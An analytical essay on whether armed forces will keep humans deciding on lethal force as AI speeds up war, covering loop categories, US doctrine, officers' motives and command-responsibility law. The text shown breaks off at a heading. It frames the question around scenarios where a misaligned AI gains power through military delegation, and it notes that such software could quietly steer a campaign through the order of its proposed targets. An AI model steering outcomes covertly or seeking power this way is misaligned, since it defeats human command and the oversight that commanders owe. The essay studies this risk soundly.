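# Why militaries may keep humans in command despite pressure for speed

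## What human command means, and how speed presses on it

Human command of armed force means that a person with lawful authority decides when, where and against whom a military uses violence. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does part of the work behind such decisions, such as sorting surveillance images, proposing targets and steering drones. In some scenarios of AI catastrophe, war carries this much further. These scenarios assume that machines act faster than people, so forces that wait for their officers to decide lose to faster opponents, and every side eventually puts machines in command, even if reluctantly. Sceptics answer that armed forces have their own reasons to refuse. Commanders want to control what their units do, and somebody has to be accountable for a strike that goes wrong.

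The dispute matters because in some of these scenarios, generals at war hand weapons and authority to a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The AI could gain power this way that it could not have seized, but this path to catastrophe is much narrower if militaries would refuse the handover even under pressure.

Delegation here means giving a machine the authority, not just the ability, to make a decision that a person made before. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, describes the Altius drones of the US company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call to attack or abort. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, but it fits the sceptics' case, since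 the drone could do more than its users let it do. The restraint may also be easy to remove, because much of it lies in operating procedure, which a military can rewrite far faster than it can build a new drone.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the repeating cycle from sensing to shooting. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop watches and can stop an action, while a human out of the loop cannot intervene in time.

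The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to the categories in US policy. A semi-autonomous weapon (human in the loop) engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A supervised autonomous weapon (human on the loop) lets operators monitor and halt its engagements. A fully autonomous weapon (human out of the loop), once activated, selects and engages targets without further operator intervention.

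The line between these categories is not always clear. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target before launch, even though nobody can call it back. Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Current US definitions don't settle whether the commander's approval covers each tank the swarm then hunts down separately, so a human "in the loop" may have approved the attack based on information that is out of date.

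Supervision has a different weakness because it depends on the operator having time to intervene. An operator who needs eight seconds to understand a situation and press the stop button cannot veto an engagement that ends in five. The manual still describes the weapon as supervised, and the operator still sits at the console, but in practice the human is out of the loop. This can happen without anyone deciding to delegate anything, simply because the weapon or the threat got faster.

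Sources disagree on whether any army already fields a weapon that works with no human involvement. Ukrainian intelligence describes the Russian V2U, in use since February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself in striking it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, states in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, though Russia has come closest, but in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

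### Three decisions a military could delegate

Arguments about "handing war to machines" tend to treat decisions of very different importance as one. The smallest is whether to fire a single weapon. When a warship's radar picks up an incoming missile, for example, a person or a machine must decide whether to launch an interceptor. The target is an object, the place is known, and the authority to fire ends when the attack does. US policy exempts supervised weapons that defend a site or vessel against sudden or massed attack from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

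Letting software choose targets across a campaign gives it much more authority. A headquarters staff must decide which of thousands of depots, bridges, radars and command posts to strike, in what order and with what. The US military does part of this work with the Maven Smart System, targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal program of record in March 2026. Suppose such software ranks five hundred sites and pairs each with an aircraft, and the staff signs the list. The software has then determined where the campaign directs its force, even if pilots still approve the release of every bomb.

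CSIS argues on these grounds that the lethal decision is made in the software that commands the drones, and that the official definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that software. The argument about the definition is good, but the paper's evidence that armies have delegated the decision to software is weaker. Its main example is Delta, the Ukrainian software that connects drones, sensors and units in one network. In the typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike the paper describes, three to six people take part and a commander still decides whether to engage.

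The decision above both of these is whether to escalate by striking a new country, attacking an enemy's capital or using a nuclear weapon. Political leaders claim this decision for themselves, but delegating lower-level decisions can lead to escalation they did not choose. An air-defence battery that shoots down a neutral state's aircraft may widen the war, and so may a target list that includes a nuclear power's early-warning radars.

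The middle decision matters most for the catastrophe scenarios. A misaligned system would gain very little from controlling when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles, but a great deal from choosing what an army attacks week after week. So the fact that navies automate their guns is poor evidence that generals will give up command.

### Why the human step becomes the slowest

A military responds to a threat in four steps. Sensors detect something, a person or a program identifies it as hostile, friendly or neutral, somebody decides what to do about it, and a weapon carries out the decision. Speed pressure is the military disadvantage of waiting for a human decision when the threat or the enemy moves faster.

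Machines have shortened every step in the chain except the decision, because an officer still needs about as long as ever to read a screen, doubt what it shows and ask a question. The Delta system merges feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic sensors, and automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine, as CSIS reports. Some loitering munitions can follow a selected target even after the radio link fails.

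Suppose a strike takes ten minutes from first detection to impact, with eight minutes spent on sensing, identification and flight, and two on an officer's decision. If better machines cut the eight minutes to 48 seconds, the strike takes 168 seconds, and the officer's two minutes make up 71 per cent of the total instead of 20. Anyone who wants another large gain in speed will then look at the officer's decision time.

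In air defence the same arithmetic can leave no time at all. Assume that a ship's radar detects a missile at 20 kilometres and that the missile flies at 300 metres a second. It arrives in about 67 seconds. If detection and tracking take 10 seconds and the interceptor needs 20 to fly out, a person has some 37 seconds to decide. Triple the missile's speed and it arrives in 22 seconds, which is less than the machines need by themselves. Numbers press as hard as velocity does. Ten of the slower missiles arriving together leave one officer under four seconds each. (The figures are invented for illustration; real ranges and flight times vary widely.)

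Campaign planning has no such sharp deadline. A depot that is there at noon is usually still there at one o'clock, though the enemy may use an hour's delay to move, hide or strike first. The pressure on the staff comes from the number of targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report of June 2026, says that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average overstates the haste, since many officers work in parallel and staffs can prepare target lists long before a war. Still, nobody at the top can have examined each target afresh at that rate.

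Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, becomes a risk here. A tired reviewer with a long queue will quickly approve the output of a system that has usually been right. In the first days of the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school. According to NOTUS, outdated data had reportedly labelled the school as a military facility. The report does not attribute the error to AI, but a hurried approval can let this kind of error through because the label looks the same on the screen whether it is current or years old.

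Unreliable communications also push militaries to give drones more autonomy, though this pressure is often described as a need for speed. Most drones depend on a radio link to their operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. When that happens, the operator cannot control the drone, and thinking faster would not help. An army may therefore give drones more autonomy for this reason as readily in a slow war as in a fast one.

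### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military has begun to write the pressure for speed into its doctrine. In April 2026 it approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not release it. Bloomberg News reviewed it and reported the changes in June, in a story that NDTV carried.

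A new chapter on the future of targeting looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, as the doctrine describes it, a human initiates actions, so this change would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that AI will shorten the cycle from sensor to shooter and raise the tempo of operations.

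That sentence is only a forecast, qualified by "may", in a chapter about the future, and it does not authorise any weapon. Elsewhere, by contrast, the doctrine says forces must take care to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when and against what a force may fire). The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions, but does not supply them.

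The Joint Staff now holds that machines may have to act alone and that commanders will answer for what the machines do. Commanders who take this responsibility seriously have a strong motive to resist letting machines act alone, but if they do not, it serves only to assign blame afterwards.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes present practice, and the doctrine's forecast does not contradict it. But the statement does not specify which decisions are critical, which leaves a large gap in the assurance.

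### What US policy requires now

The Department of Defense's binding directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

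The directive does not set a general rule that a human be in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and human judgment means human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The US government explained in 2018 that the "appropriate" level of human judgment is not fixed and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. On that reading, a commander who studies an area, judges that only enemy vehicles are in it, and releases an autonomous weapon there for an hour may well have met the standard.

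Pentagon officials sometimes claim more than the directive says. One told NOTUS that, according to the directive, the department has never used autonomous capabilities without an operator in the loop. The text does not support this, since it expressly allows weapons that select and engage targets with a person only supervising. The official may have meant that American forces have in practice kept a person in the loop. If so, the restraint is a habit rather than a rule, which matters when forecasting what they would do in wartime.

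The directive's second limit is that it covers only weapon systems. Just Security and CSIS both observe that software that plans a campaign and recommends courses of action fits its categories poorly. The written standard is therefore firmer on the decision to fire a single shot than on the choice of targets across a war, where delegation would matter more.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that he is not very worried about further changes because he trusts the military to put reliability first when it deploys weapons. He also said that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of humans into law, which suggests that he does not think institutional habit is a complete safeguard.

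The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No public report of a reissue had appeared by 2 December 2026. The directive may still have been reissued, since the targeting doctrine changed in April without an announcement, and the requirement to notify Congress of any change within 30 days does not extend to the public. The 2023 text remains the latest known version of the policy.

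The department's leaders are also pressing for faster buying and fielding. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In a memorandum of 28 September on defences against drones, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such systems, though ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* notes that the memorandum leaves the rules for their operational use unchanged. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan for a four-star headquarters for unmanned and autonomous warfare, with an initial capability due by October 2027. None of this takes a decision away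 from a human operator, but it does create senior officers whose standing will depend on the success of autonomous weapons, and the sceptical reply must account for them too.

Institutional restraints counter these pressures. They are features of military or political organisation that lead it to keep a person making a decision. Commanders want forces that do what they intend. The law can hold them liable for crimes by their subordinates, and a failure that breaks no law can still end a career. Automated air defences have killed friendly aircrew, most notoriously in Iraq in 2003, and testers distrust systems that work in the conditions they were built for but fail without warning elsewhere. Political leaders want to decide for themselves how far a war goes, especially where nuclear weapons are concerned, and the rulers of China and Russia have their own reasons to keep tight control over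 whoever commands their forces. But militaries already let machines fire in short-range defence, a person can approve strikes without really deciding anything, and a state that expects defeat to destroy it may accept risks that it would refuse in a smaller war.

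## Why commanders want to keep control

Commanders who oppose delegation may be defending their professional standing, their service's posts and money, or a belief that machines would command badly. Their public statements rarely show which, because all three motives lead to the same praise of human judgment. The motive matters for forecasting because each one weakens under different conditions. A better machine can persuade an officer who doubts machines, but it further threatens one whose standing depends on doing the work the machine now does. An officer who is protecting a budget may accept delegation once the funding shifts.

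### Standing, posts and budgets

An officer who commands a brigade of several thousand soldiers has usually spent about twenty years in uniform. Senior officers who rose the same way picked her for each new post, largely on how she had led in the last one. The profession selects for judgment in command, and its members believe they are good at it, so an officer can easily take a proposal to hand that judgment to software as a verdict on her career.

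Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, an essay from the US National Defense University, raise a professional objection to AI systems that exceed the commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or expected. They call this "insubordination by algorithm". They also argue that commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace of decisions, which a system built for speed may not allow. But the charge of insubordination would not apply to a machine that did exactly what its commander wanted, even if it took over many other people's decisions.

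The US Army War College, which educates future senior leaders, promotes a similar view. Its press writes in the foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) that advantage will not come from "replacing military judgment with faster computation". AI helped to write the foreword, according to a note beneath it. That may not contradict the press's view, since senior officers have long left drafting to their staffs and kept decisions for themselves.

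A military service also has interests of its own. A squadron of crewed aircraft gives an air force a commander's post, pilots who may become generals, a base and a yearly budget. A machine that makes the squadron unnecessary threatens all of these. The US Air Force's early handling of drones is an example. In a 2008 speech to Air Force officers, Robert Gates, then defense secretary, complained that getting more surveillance aircraft, including drones, to Iraq and Afghanistan had been like pulling teeth. The Air Force later made the Reaper drone a regular part of its operations.

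The Air Force accepted aircraft without a pilot on board but kept an officer to decide whether to fire. The Reaper can fly on autopilot while people still make its targeting decisions, as Lushenko (2023) points out in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. Critics of the sceptical reply can cite this as evidence that services resist and then give in on how aircraft are flown, but it doesn't show that they give in on who decides to fire.

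Service interest is the least reliable restraint of the three motives, because it can also favour automation. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. A service that wants a share of this money has to propose programmes that use AI. Whoever runs the planned headquarters for autonomous warfare would have the same interest in autonomous machines that fighter generals had in piloted aircraft.

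### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) offer a more serious argument for the belief that machines would command badly. In *Prediction and Judgment*, they argue that AI makes people more important in war because it makes prediction easier but leaves judgment scarce. They set out the reasoning earlier in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using the available data to fill in missing information, and judgment means deciding how much to value each possible outcome.

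Suppose a drone films trucks crossing a bridge, and software estimates a 90 per cent chance that they are carrying ammunition. Whether to destroy the bridge depends on how badly the commander wants to stop the ammunition, how many refugees use the same road, and whether his own army will need the bridge in a month. More drone footage would not show how much each of these should matter, so somebody has to decide that.

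When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper bread sells more butter. By the same economic logic, armies with AI will make far more predictions and need more judgment to go with them. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the need for human judgment to vary by task. Where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, machines can take over. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require hard judgments, so people and machines should share the work. In strategy and command, the data are sparse and the judgments hard, so people keep the advantage. Automation is risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine may then pursue the goal by firing on civilians or friendly troops.

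This theory implies that armies that adopt AI will need more people who exercise judgment, with better education and at lower ranks than before. Goldfarb and Lindsay would be wrong if an army halved its headquarters staffs, left targeting to software and fought just as well against an enemy trying to fool it. Judgment may also be predictable, which would weaken the theory. A system trained on thousands of a commander's past decisions might choose in new cases much as he would have after careful thought, and judgment would then no longer be scarce.

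Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI developed with plentiful data, many chances to train and the rule of law, whereas war is rare, confused and lawless. The point is weaker in a long war. Drones have filmed the fighting in Ukraine for years, presumably producing plenty of images for training AI to spot tanks hidden under trees. Data stay scarce for choices that a state makes a few times in a century, such as whether to open a second front. Lindsay's argument for human control is therefore strongest for the highest decisions and weakens for lower ones as the fighting continues.

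Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* that machine learning is the wrong kind of reasoning for command. It works by induction, generalising from many past cases, whereas command needs abduction, reasoning from a few odd facts to the explanation that best fits them. An enemy who openly moves bridging equipment towards a river may be about to cross, or may want his opponent to think so. Past crossings are a poor guide, because the enemy has studied them too. Hunter and Bowen hold that more data and computing power will not solve this.

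One counterexample would refute a claim of impossibility. An AI system could command one side in a series of war games against experienced officers, who would try deceptions that were not in its training material. If it recognized them about as often as human commanders do, then either machine learning can manage abduction or command does not need it. The failures of present systems are much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Military Strategy Magazine describes an experiment at the US Army War College, with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, in which large language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory. Developers may fix all of these problems, and the magazine expresses doubts only about the near term.

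Hunter and Bowen wrote their paper because they think many defence and government leaders have a false picture of AI and are acting on it. If Hunter and Bowen are right, the sceptical reply is weaker, because many of those leaders do not hold the belief that is supposed to restrain them.

Anthony King, a professor of war studies, bases his argument on what armed forces have done so far. *Digital Targeting* (King 2024) found that they had used AI mainly to process data for targeting, and much less to automate weapons. *AI, Automation, and War* (King 2025) concludes that AI will not replace human commanders. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, King says a human commander must still judge the political consequences of a strike, negotiate with diplomats and persuade superiors. His forecast covers only about the next five years. It would be wrong if, by around 2030, some military let software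 choose targets and commit units in a campaign with no commander able to reject its choices.

In a short review of the book, Alnajar credits King with drawing on conversations with 126 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, but argues that his evidence from Gaza is hard to reconcile with his thesis. Israeli officers there had 20 seconds to confirm that a target proposed by software was male. King answers that even deference to AI is "a collective human choice". That may be true, but it makes his thesis very hard to test, because no amount of deference to the machine could count as evidence against it.

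### What officers said in surveys

Lushenko measured officers' attitudes in a survey experiment at the US Army War College and the Naval War College in October 2023. He oversampled field-grade officers (majors to colonels, and their naval equivalents) because the next generals and admirals will come from this group. He randomly assigned the officers to five groups. Four groups read about an AI-enabled technology used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight. The fifth, the baseline group, read a version that left out these details. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it on a scale of one to five.

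Trust was lowest when a machine oversaw strategic decisions, at 18.8 per cent below the baseline, and support for this use fell by 18.3 per cent. When AI helped with strategy but a human kept oversight, trust was 10.5 per cent below the baseline.

The officers were more accepting of tactical AI. Of the four kinds, they gave most support to tactical AI under machine oversight, where the difference from the baseline was only around 6.5 per cent. They supported it more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to fight in a way they would not choose, because they expect the side that detects and fires on targets faster to win. On this reading, pressure for speed outweighed their distrust. Officers who feared that the United States would fall behind other countries also tended to trust the technology more, while those with more education trusted it less.

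This was a convenience sample and does not represent the US military as a whole. An officer also risks nothing by filling in a form, so her rating is weak evidence of what she would do if her brigade were under fire and the enemy were shooting first. Hurt pride and honest doubt would both lower trust in a machine strategist, and the ratings do not distinguish between them. For the catastrophe scenarios, the largest gap in the survey's design is that Lushenko compared battlefield uses with strategy but did not separately test the choice of targets across a whole campaign, which lies between the two.

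An earlier survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked the American controllers who call in air strikes for ground troops about drones and crewed aircraft. The controllers preferred crewed aircraft, especially when friendly troops were in danger. A human crew decides whether to fire in both cases, so the survey shows that the controllers wanted a pilot overhead. It doesn't show whether they wanted a human to make the decision, although people often cite it as evidence of distrust of automation.

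### Resistance that wore off

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System, is a better test than drones because its software took over part of the thinking. Kraus recounts its history in a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In 2017 the Maven team sent algorithms to Somalia to pick out objects in drone footage, but the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. In 2018 Maven reached over 60 sites, but many of its intended users remained reluctant.

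The war in Ukraine changed this. By May 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was using Maven to find Russian targets and pass them to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The software later spread to every US service. The official who in 2022 took over the agency that had absorbed much of Maven's work was a pointed sceptic at first, but was fully won over within a few years.

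The operators in Somalia had objected to the tool because it worked badly, and they stopped objecting once its faults were fixed. Professional pride did little to slow the spread either, perhaps because Maven left commanders in command and relieved them of work they had never valued. One officer described agreeing with its conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during the Ukraine effort, had reached the top of the profession on his judgment in command. Yet he told Manson that "all this stuff will become automated" in the end, and that adversaries would make the choice for the United States.

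### How a headquarters can bypass its brigades

Senior commanders also have a reason to want AI, because it can take decisions away from their subordinates. Western armies practise mission command, in which the commander states the aim and lets subordinates choose how to reach it. They do this partly because a distant headquarters could never see enough, or react fast enough, to direct everything itself. AI weakens that reason. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that where a commander can specify in advance what to do in which conditions, one judgment can cover many cases, and this encourages an organisation to concentrate decisions at the top.

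A hypothetical army corps has four brigades. Each brigade flies its own drones, and its commander decides which of the targets they find are worth attacking, about 30 a day. The corps then installs software that receives all the drone feeds directly. The corps commander sets a rule to fire on any rocket launcher in range if no building stands within 300 metres of it. The software finds launchers, checks them against the rule and proposes an artillery battery to attack each one. One officer at corps headquarters approves the strike. The order goes straight to the battery, and the brigade commanders hear about it afterwards.

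The corps commander now controls where the shells go, and no brigade uses them on its own priorities. But he no longer benefits from what the brigade commanders know. For example, one of them may have spared an enemy launcher for two days because its crew kept leading his drones towards an ammunition depot.

The corps commander set out to take decisions from four colonels, but the workload then moves most of those decisions to the program that applies his rule. Over a twelve-hour day, 120 targets leave the approving officer six minutes for each. Software that monitors every feed will find more targets than the brigades did, and 600 targets would leave her 72 seconds for each. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, expect officers under such pressure to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine, or change its settings so that it handles more cases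 alone.

XVIII Airborne Corps had some of the means to do this in 2022, but it passed its targets to another country's army and did not bypass any of its own brigades. AI does not have to centralise command either. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that Western armies are well placed to use AI to empower junior commanders because they have a tradition of decentralised decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise expect judgment to spread downwards where situations are too varied for rules made in advance. Still, a general with access to the feeds will be tempted to use them, and his colonels cannot overrule him.

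### Which decisions the motive protects

Commanders most want to keep control where a machine would set the aims of a war or decide how far to widen it. Pride and the argument from judgment both apply there, and the officers in Lushenko's study trusted machine-supervised strategy least. The advice officers read draws the line in the same place. *Neocentaur*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, would rule out deference to generative AI at the strategic level and allow it at lower levels only by deliberate decision. Commanders have little of their own standing at stake in the control of a single weapon, since generals do not build careers on deciding when a ship's gun should fire at a missile.

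In campaign targeting, where a misaligned system would have most to gain, the desire to keep control gives some officers a reason to resist AI and others a reason to welcome it. A corps commander who would never take orders from a machine may welcome one that gives orders in his name, and he will probably feel more in command than before. He would react if the system openly broke his rule, but he would be much less likely to notice if it kept to the rule and still steered the campaign through the order in which it proposed targets. James Johnson, writing for the European Leadership Network, warns that AI could become a commander in fact without anyone choosing to appoint it. The brigade and battalion commanders who lose decisions to the system are best placed to object, but they do not choose the software that the headquarters above them installs.

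## Legal responsibility and officers' careers

A corps commander who enjoys giving orders through software may still hesitate to use it if he has to answer for what it attacks. Command responsibility is a commander's legal liability for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Career accountability means being relieved of command, denied promotion or reprimanded after a failure, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Armed forces end far more careers than they hold war-crimes trials, although sceptics of the catastrophe scenarios tend to cite the law. Fear of losing a command does not always give an officer a reason to keep a person in the decision.

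### What the law asks of a commander

In the last year of the Second World War, Japanese troops killed many thousands of civilians in the Philippines, where General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded. An American military commission tried him in Manila in late 1945 for failing in his duty to control his men. His lawyers argued that he had not ordered the killings and had not known of them because American attacks had wrecked his communications. The commission sentenced him to death, the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the army hanged him in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that the United States had done all it could to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and had then condemned him for lacking it.

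Lawyers still dispute whether the commission that convicted Yamashita inferred from the scale of the killing that he must have known about it, or decided that his knowledge did not matter. If it did not matter, a general who gave command of his forces to a machine whose decisions he could not follow would be in nearly the same position, and the law would give him a strong reason to refuse the machine.

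Later treaties require more proof. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, a superior is responsible for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or should have concluded this from information he had, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes his forces commit because he failed to control them properly. This applies if he knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them to the proper authorities.

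The United States has ratified neither treaty, and China and Russia have not joined the court. American military manuals apply a similar standard of what a commander knew or should have known, but a US prosecutor would more likely charge an American officer with dereliction of duty, which requires no crime by a subordinate.

### Whether the elements fit a machine

The treaties assume that the subordinate is a person. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that a commander trains soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment when training fails. Neither applies to a weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue instead that a commander's control over an autonomous weapon resembles his control over troops, since he can direct it, withdraw it, or confine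 it to an area, a type of target or a period of time. Spadaro replies that commanders make the same choices about every weapon they have. Such control does not make a howitzer a subordinate, so her argument is stronger under current law.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them to the authorities. The International Criminal Court used this definition in its case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, and listed signs of such control, including the power to issue orders, to discipline and to withdraw forces. A commander can switch off many machines, so this element fits machines better than the first does. But a commander who releases a swarm he cannot recall has less control over it than one who keeps a radio link, so by this test the case against him is weaker.

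The knowledge requirement is harder to apply. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that commanders often lack the technical expertise to anticipate how an autonomous weapon will behave, which makes it difficult to say what they should have known. Statistics would not fully solve this. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one in one attack out of 200. A commander who authorises 400 attacks can expect about two such mistakes, but he doesn't know in which attacks they will occur, and he foresees accidents rather than crimes. The better legal question is whether he took feasible precautions and weighed the expected harm to civilians. Those duties fall on anyone who plans an attack, whether or not they command subordinates.

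A commander can fulfill the duty to prevent reasonably well with a machine, by shrinking the area in which it operates or insisting on approving each shot. But the commander cannot fulfill the duty to punish, because a machine cannot be court-martialed, only reported as faulty or withdrawn.

The largest obstacle is that command responsibility makes a commander liable for somebody else's crime. Spadaro argues that the subordinate must have committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and a machine has no guilty mind. The human operator often hasn't committed a crime either, because an operator who released the weapon in good faith did not intend the result. The law-review article *War Torts* similarly concludes that nobody is directly liable for a violation unless someone intended it or acted recklessly.

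Part of the doctrine of command responsibility still applies to autonomous weapons. A commander who learns that his drone crews are knowingly releasing weapons that will hit civilians in crowded streets must stop them, because the crews are his human subordinates. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, even proposes the doctrine as a model for defining how much control people should keep. But the doctrine poses little threat of prison to commanders, even when all their subordinates are human. The International Criminal Court first convicted someone under it in 2016, in the Bemba case. Its appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they thought the trial judges had ignored the limits on what a distant commander could do. An officer deciding whether to let software choose his targets has little reason to fear a war-crimes trial over its accidental errors.

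### Who deserves the blame, and who expects it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a truly autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and a system that learns will make choices they could not predict. The commander ordered its deployment, but the more autonomous the weapon is, the less that order determines whom it kills. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Since Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

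The step about the commander is the weakest, because a commander who may be unable to predict what the weapon will do can know this and still release it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a Pentagon institute in Honolulu, bases the military reply on this point. Rifles and cruise missiles have no intentions, so the intent has always lain with whoever authorised their use. A commander who sets the types of target and the limits within which a system may fire remains responsible for what he has delegated. Filler holds that if nobody can reliably understand how a system will behave in a given setting, nobody may lawfully or ethically use it there, which makes unpredictability a reason to blame the commander rather than excuse him.

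This answers Sparrow's argument when a commander freely chose the weapon and had time to learn its limits. It is less convincing when a headquarters installs software that its superiors have certified, orders staff to use it, and gives them a week to learn its limits. Filler divides responsibility among developers, operators, commanders and states, and says this clarifies accountability without diluting it. That seems optimistic, since each of the four can blame the other three.

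In predicting whether militaries will keep humans in command, it matters less who deserves the blame for a machine's mistakes than who expects to get it. A commander who expects to be blamed has reason to refuse the machine, or at least to demand tests and limit it to a small area. A commander who expects to escape blame may welcome it, because a mistake that would have been his now counts as a technical fault. Filler calls this a "moral car wash", and Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, warn that AI's appearance of neutrality can speed impunity. Sparrow argued against autonomous weapons on the grounds that no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do. If courts-martial accepted that argument while armies kept buying the weapons, officers would have one less reason to refuse them.

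### How an officer loses a command without a trial

After a serious failure, a senior US commander appoints an officer to investigate. The investigator gathers statements and records and usually has to find only that something more likely than not happened, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Superiors can relieve a commander without waiting for the investigator's findings. They can do so because they have lost confidence in him, which is the Navy's standard phrase, and don't have to find that he broke a rule. A letter of reprimand can do similar damage more slowly. Promotion boards read it, the Senate confirms promotions from major upward, and an officer whom the boards pass over eventually has to retire.

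The Navy applies this most strictly. In Filler's example, a captain is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently collides with another ship. She still loses her command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her.

The collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017 shows how quickly officers can lose their commands after an accident, and that faulty automation is not much of a defence. Ten sailors died. Two days later the Navy relieved the three-star admiral who commanded the Seventh Fleet, long before any investigation was complete, though another fatal collision had also happened under his command that June. The McCain's captain later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. *Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review on how software contributes to military accidents, recounts that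 the Navy at first blamed the crew and that later investigations, which came after both officers had lost their commands, found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Officers have also lost their posts over wrongful attacks. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 civilians. General John Campbell said at a press conference that the people who requested and carried out the strike had not properly verified the target, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The final investigation found breaches of the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement but no war crime. The military still sent five service members home, including an officer it removed from command, according to the same magazine. Israel's army dismissed two officers within a week of the drone strikes that killed seven aid workers from the charity World Central Kitchen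 in Gaza in April 2024.

These consequences are not automatic. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and disciplined nobody. The low standard of proof for removing an officer gives superiors discretion, which they can use just as easily to protect him.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

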